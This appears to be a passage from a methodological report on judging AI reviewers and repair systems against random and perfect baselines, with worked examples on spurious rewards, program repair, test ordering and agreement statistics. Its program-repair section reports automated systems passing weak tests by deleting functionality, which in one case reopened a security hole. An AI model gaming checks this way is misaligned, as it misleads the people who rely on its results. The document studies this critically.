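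The difference between training on correct and random rewards also depends on the model and the test. Random rewards lowered the scores of some Llama and OLMo models. In those cases, correct rewards add more than the gain over no training, just as a good reviewer adds more than its net gain when random retries do harm. On ten-step arithmetic, nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from the correct rewards. A researcher who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 would conclude that correct rewards matter little, while one who tested only OLMo would conclude that they are essential. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control.

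The share of the available gain needs more careful interpretation here than in a retry loop. Of the five rules, the majority vote is closest to an AI reviewer because it needs no answer key. It captured 5.7 of the 7.7 points, or 74%. But rewarding common wrong answers captured 35%, which can't reflect good judgement. Shao and colleagues suggest that this rule still helps because many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, and because the model must state a readable answer to earn the reward. The wrong-answer arm trained only on questions where the majority vote was wrong, so its questions differed from those in the random arm.

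Coin-flip rewards aren't a close match for true rewards either. With 16 answers per question, they almost always give a mix of 0s and 1s, so nearly every question changes the model. True rewards don't change the model on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. A closer control would be to check the 16 answers, then shuffle the rewards among them. A question with 4 right answers would still have 4 rewarded answers, with the same weights in the update, but the rewards would no longer show which answers were right.

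## Random and perfect baselines in software testing, algorithm selection and statistics

Shuffling verdicts to see whether they matter is an old idea. Researchers in software testing, algorithm selection and statistics compared their methods with random and perfect baselines long before language models began reviewing each other's work. Some of their mistakes have reappeared in work on AI review.

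### Random search in program repair

GenProg repairs bugs in C programs by imitating evolution. It makes random edits to a faulty program, runs a test suite on each variant, and breeds new variants from those that pass the most tests. It stops when a variant passes them all. In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues replaced the breeding with random search and called the result RSRepair. They found that RSRepair needed fewer trial patches and fewer test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 buggy versions of seven real programs. They advised anyone who proposes a technique based on optimization to compare it with random search.

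Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, suggest why the breeding didn't help. Most bugs in GenProg's benchmark make only one test fail, so a variant that is halfway to a fix passes no more tests than the original faulty program. GenProg therefore can't use the number of passed tests to identify which variants are getting closer.

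They also examined the repairs and found that some test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, so the systems had accepted many patches that produced wrong output. The table below includes AE, a repair system that tries to avoid testing equivalent patches, and Kali, which Qi, Long and colleagues built for comparison. Kali can only delete code, force an "if" condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early.

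| | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | Patch passes the tests | Patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Of the 24 bugs that RSRepair attempted, GenProg has a passing patch for 12, RSRepair for 10 and Kali for 14, and all three correctly fix the same two. For 14 of the 24 bugs, none of the RSRepair patches that Qi, Long and colleagues examined passes the tests once the output is checked, so the 2014 speed comparison is weaker than it looked.

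Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amount to deleting functionality. When the only test of a feature fails, removing the feature can make that test pass. One deletion removed an integer overflow check and reopened a known security hole. Qi, Long and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs where it had produced them. After another round of added tests, GenProg found no patches.

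Kali is a useful control because it lacks the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Developers could likewise give an AI reviewer work from a generator that can't do the task, such as one that deletes whatever feature fails, and count how much of it the reviewer accepts. The random search differs from a random reviewer because it changed how GenProg produced patches but still used the tests to decide which to accept. That makes it closer to the fresh attempts in Verma's experiment.

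### Random sampling against program evolution

Researchers have revived the evolutionary approach using language models. AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart ShinkaEvolve show a model some of the programs found so far and prompt it to write better ones. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, compared both systems with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One problem is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

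Their simplest baseline generates many programs from scratch with the model and keeps the best one. A sequential version also gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring the better ones.

The published counts vary. The abstract on the NeurIPS site, also by Gideoni and colleagues, has random sampling matching or beating ShinkaEvolve on eight problems, while their research group's page gives seven for the sequential version. A fuller comparison followed from Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. It gave each method $20 per problem, the same minimal prompts and models from the same family. Their count of "matches or exceeds" is four problems for sampling from scratch and six for the sequential version, but it includes ties:

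| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written from scratch | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential version | 4 | 2 | 3 |

"Competitive" is a fair description of the sequential version but generous for sampling from scratch. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so some of these results could easily change in a rerun.

The problem setup mattered more than the search method. All the methods improved one bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. Prompts may matter too. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Six runs are weak evidence, but Li and Li similarly found that adding one sentence to the prompt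 tripled their fresh-attempt score.

Both simple sampling baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems, but sampling from scratch matched or beat a specialized system in only two of ten machine-learning competitions. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these baselines do worse in the three domains it tests, although the method it proposes instead is also simple.

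In another experiment, the search methods designed scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of model calls, for solving competition mathematics. Each method kept the design that scored highest on a small validation set. On new questions, the chosen designs lost more than 10 points. A plain majority vote lost about five and scored higher than all of them. The new questions were probably harder, but that can't explain why the chosen designs lost more than the majority vote. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky designs. After ten evaluations of each final design, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the one from random sampling.

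A developer who tries fifty reviewer prompts and keeps the best has the same problem, and needs to retest that prompt on new tasks. A fair baseline for the search is fifty prompts written without feedback. The results on the nine mathematical problems apply less well to reviewer prompts, because on those problems a program computes each score exactly and picking the best sample takes no judgement.

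### The best and the average order of tests

Large software projects rerun their tests after each change. Test prioritization puts the tests most likely to fail first, so that developers hear about a problem sooner. The usual score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests and m faults, it is

1 − (τ₁ + … + τₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

where τᵢ is the position of the first test that exposes fault i. Suppose there are five tests, A to E. Only D exposes the first fault, while either B or E exposes the second.

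| Order | First fault found at test | Second fault found at test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible (D, B, A, C, E) | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A prioritization tool (B, A, D, C, E) | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Random order, on average | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Alphabetical | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Worst possible (A, C, B, E, D) | 5 | 3 | 0.30 |

The tool gains half of the 0.20 between the random and perfect scores, but this is weak evidence of skill because 37% of random orders would score at least 0.70. The alphabetical order does worse than a random one, which shows that the random score is a minimum only for methods with some skill.

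The random row can be calculated without simulation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Random Regression Test Prioritization*, by Yi, Wang and colleagues, derives the average position of the first test that exposes a fault when n tests run in random order. If k tests expose the fault, any other test is equally likely to fall into each of the k + 1 gaps before, between and after them. It therefore comes before all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), which puts the first exposing test at position (n + 1)/(k + 1) on average. With five tests, that average is 3 for the first fault, which one test exposes, and 2 for the second, which two tests expose.

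Of the 100 most cited papers on test prioritization, 56 compare their methods with random orders. Before Yi and colleagues' work, all such comparisons relied on samples, usually of 20 to 1,000 orders. Yi and colleagues prove that the true mean and median scores of random orders are never below 0.5. At least five of the papers plot a mean or median below 0.5, presumably because they sampled too few orders. In at least three, including the most cited paper in the field, the distribution of random scores is skewed when it should be symmetric.

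Random orders also have to obey the same constraints as real ones. Many systems run all the tests in a file together. Suppose there are 100 tests in ten files of ten, and one fault that every test in one file exposes. Shuffling all 100 tests gives an average score of 0.91, because one of the ten exposing tests usually comes up early. Shuffling only the order of the files gives 0.55. A tool that keeps files together and scores 0.80 is therefore much better than chance, but it would look worse than chance if compared with a shuffle of all 100 tests.

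AI review needs the same care whenever a reviewer has limited time and must choose what to check first, as in Lijo's experiment with financial briefs. If the reviewer has to open whole documents, its random control must too. Where a formula gives the control's expected score, estimating it from a few random runs only adds noise. APFD carries over badly to AI review because it assumes that every test will eventually run, so a bad order only delays finding a fault. A reviewer that runs out of time or accepts a wrong answer may never find the error.

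### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Random testing runs a program on randomly chosen inputs until one fails. Adaptive random testing spreads the inputs out. A common version draws several random candidates before each test and runs the one farthest from all earlier inputs. The idea is that failing inputs tend to lie close together, so the neighbours of an input that worked will probably work too.

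Many papers reported that adaptive random testing finds the first failure in fewer tests than random testing. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that all the evidence came from simulations or from case studies with unreasonably high failure rates.

Counting only tests leaves out the computation needed to choose each input, which grows as failures become rarer. Suppose the adaptive method considers ten candidates per test and needs half as many tests as random testing. If one input in 100 fails, random testing takes 100 tests on average and the adaptive method takes 50. Choosing those 50 takes about 12,000 distance calculations, or about 245 for each test saved. If one input in a million fails, the adaptive method saves 500,000 tests but makes 1.25 trillion calculations, or 2.5 million for each test saved.

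In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) responded that he would continue to disbelieve any conclusions about testing based on artificially injected faults until he saw evidence to the contrary. His group's tool, AutoTest, looks for real mistakes in real software. It recognizes them by checking conditions that programmers have written into the code.

His objection is serious for any claim about how failing inputs cluster, since planted faults may cluster differently from real ones. It matters less for the computing time of the distance calculations, which grows with the number of tests whether the faults are planted or real.

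The arguments on both sides of the dispute also apply to AI review. The experimenter knows for certain where planted errors are, as in Lijo's briefs, but they may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. A reviewer that looks good per attempt may look bad once its own computing is counted, as Mirzaei found for self-correction. But random testing has an advantage that a random reviewer lacks, because generating another random input takes almost no computing. Another attempt by a large model may take more computing than a careful review, and in that case some selectivity is worth the computing it requires.

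### The best fixed choice in algorithm selection

For hard tasks such as scheduling, no one solver is fastest on every problem. Algorithm selection means predicting which of several solvers to run on each new problem. Researchers compare a selector with two baselines. The single best solver is the one with the best average performance over all the problems. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that picks the fastest solver for every problem.

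This invented example gives running times in seconds:

| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Selector | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Problem 2 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Problem 3 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Problem 4 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 70 | 25 | 12.5 |

Solver A is the single best. The closed gap is the fraction of the distance from the single best to the virtual best that the selector covers, here (50 − 25)/(50 − 12.5), or 67%. It has the same form as the share of the available gain but starts from a harder baseline. Picking a solver at random takes 60 seconds on average, and measured from there the selector would cover 74% of the distance to the virtual best. Always running solver A would cover 21%, although it involves no selection. The closed gap is zero for always running A and negative for a selector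 that does worse than A.

The stricter baseline changes some earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues' judge captured 25% of the possible gain over a random pick, but its closed gap, measured from the best of the three models, was 18%.

A reviewer that can return work is also a selector, choosing whether to keep or revise each answer. The single best option is whichever of "never review" and "always retry" scores higher. In the first worked example, the reviewer captured 58% of the available gain, but its closed gap, measured from "always retry", was (67.8 − 66.0)/(72.0 − 66.0), or 30%. When the generator's accuracy was 90%, the single best option was "never review", and the closed gap was 40%. The closed gap is the more useful of the two measures for a developer deciding whether to install a reviewer.

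For a fair comparison, the experimenter should choose the baseline solver using problems outside the test set. If the baseline is simply the best of twenty solvers on a small test set, its score is probably partly due to luck, which makes it too hard to beat.

Luck also improves the virtual best solver's results. Suppose three solvers are equally good, and each takes either 10 or 100 seconds on any problem, with equal chance. Each averages 55 seconds, but the fastest of the three on each problem averages about 21. No selector could average less than 55, because it has to choose before the solvers run. An AI reviewer that compares finished answers can see which attempt turned out well, so pass@k is a more reasonable target for it than the virtual best solver often is for a selector.

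### Rejecting the least certain answers

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer, and an expert answers in its place. The model's confidence scores determine which answers go to the expert first. A rejection curve plots how many errors remain as the model rejects more answers, and the prediction rejection ratio compares that curve with random and perfect rejection.

In one example, five answers ordered from least to most confident are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The expert makes no mistakes.

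| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left, random rejection (average) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Errors left, least confident first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors left, perfect rejection | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the area is 5 under the random curve, 3 under the model's curve and 2 under the perfect curve. The model's area is 2 less than the random area and the perfect area is 3 less, so the ratio is 2/3, or 67%.

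Comparing pairs gives the same number. In five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the model is less confident in the wrong answer. If a is that proportion, 5/6, the ratio is 2a − 1, which is also the formula given earlier for a judge that chooses between two answers.

Some researchers drop the rejected answers instead of passing them to an expert, and measure the error rate among those that remain. With random rejection, this rate stays flat at 40%. Averaged over zero to four rejections, the same ranking scores 75% by this method, so published ratios are comparable only when they are defined the same way.

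For a reviewer that gives a score instead of a verdict, the ratio is a convenient summary because it covers every possible threshold. But two reviewers with equal ratios may differ greatly at the one threshold a team uses, like the two invented judges in the section on choosing among answers.

The larger difference between selective prediction and a review loop is who handles the rejected answers. Suppose two of five answers are wrong. In selective prediction, rejected answers go to an expert who is assumed to be correct, so rejecting all five leaves no errors. In a review loop, they go back to a generator that may fail again. If revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones, rejecting all five leaves an average of 1.7 errors, only slightly fewer than the original two.

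### Shuffling ten verdicts

A permutation test estimates how often a result at least as good as the real one would occur if the verdicts were unrelated to the answers. Suppose answers 1 to 6 are right and 7 to 10 are wrong. A reviewer that rejects answers 6 to 9 catches three of the four wrong answers and sends back one of the six right ones, so its targeting is 58 points.

There are 210 ways to distribute four rejections among ten answers. They catch the following numbers of wrong answers:

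| Wrong answers caught | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 15 | 80 | 90 | 24 | 1 |

The reviewer catches three or more in 25 of the 210 arrangements, so the p-value is 25/210, or 12%. A reviewer with no judgement would do this well about one time in eight. Only catching all four would have been convincing, with a p-value of 0.5%.

The experimenter can use the same shuffles to test the final score if they have stored a revision of every answer, including those the reviewer accepted. Suppose the revisions repair answers 7 and 8, damage answer 1 and leave the rest as they were. The real reviewer then ends with eight right answers, as many as a perfect reviewer would. The shuffled verdicts average 6.4 right answers, the same as the rate-matched random reviewer. Of the 210 arrangements, 21 reach eight, which gives a p-value of 10%. A reviewer can therefore achieve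 the entire possible gain on ten questions and still not be distinguishable from chance.

The permutation test carries over most directly from older practice, because shuffling the verdicts creates a random reviewer. When there are too many possible shuffles to list, a computer draws a few thousand at random. A reviewer can still get a low p-value by recognizing hard questions, unless the verdicts are shuffled only within groups of similar difficulty.

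### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap also uses random draws, but to estimate how much the result would change with a different set of questions. It keeps each verdict with its own answer and draws ten questions from the original ten with replacement, so some questions can appear more than once and others not at all. The estimate comes from how much the result varies across many such samples.

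In the example, review raised the score from six to eight out of ten, a gain of 20 percentage points. A bootstrap sample may include the two repaired questions several times or not at all, and the middle 95% of samples give gains of between 0 and 50 points. A permutation test would not produce this interval, because it breaks the connection between verdicts and answers and so simulates a reviewer with no judgement. The bootstrap doesn't supply a random control, because resampling the gain over no review leaves the benefit of the extra attempts in every sample.

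The bootstrap also fails when every outcome in the data is the same. If a reviewer rejects none of ten right answers, every bootstrap sample will have a false rejection rate of zero, so the interval will run from zero to zero. But a reviewer that wrongly rejects 26% of right answers would get through ten of them without a mistake about 5% of the time. When an experiment runs the same question many times, as Li and Li did with their 11 theorems, the bootstrap has to draw whole questions rather than single runs.

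### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for the amount that chance would produce. If they agree on a share A of cases, and would agree on a share C if each kept the same overall rate of acceptance but decided at random, then

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

In the example, eight of the reviewer's ten verdicts match the truth. The reviewer accepts 60% of answers and 60% are right, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Kappa is zero for a random reviewer and one for a perfect reviewer.

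Kappa is about 0.31 for the 764 NeurIPS submissions that two committees judged, and about 0.33 for the automated reviewer on older ICLR papers. A rule that rejects every paper has a kappa of zero in both cases, although its plain accuracy is close or equal to that of the committees and the automated reviewer.

Kappa's numerator, A − C, also links a reviewer's verdicts to the loop's score. In the symbols of the first worked example, it equals 2p(1 − p)(t − f), and multiplying it by (R + D)/2 gives the reviewer's lead over a rate-matched random one. In that example, agreement (A) is 82% and chance agreement (C) is 53.2%, a difference of 28.8 points. Multiplying half of that difference by 0.4, the value of R + D, gives the same 5.8-point lead as before.

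Dividing by 1 − C makes kappa harder to compare between studies. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. When half the answers are right, its kappa is 0.80. When 95% are right, its kappa falls to 0.43, even though its error rates are the same. Reporting the two error rates avoids this problem. Kappa also treats both kinds of disagreement alike, which makes sense for two human raters when neither has the answer key. In a review loop, accepting a wrong answer may release a faulty program, while rejecting a right one may only lead to another attempt.
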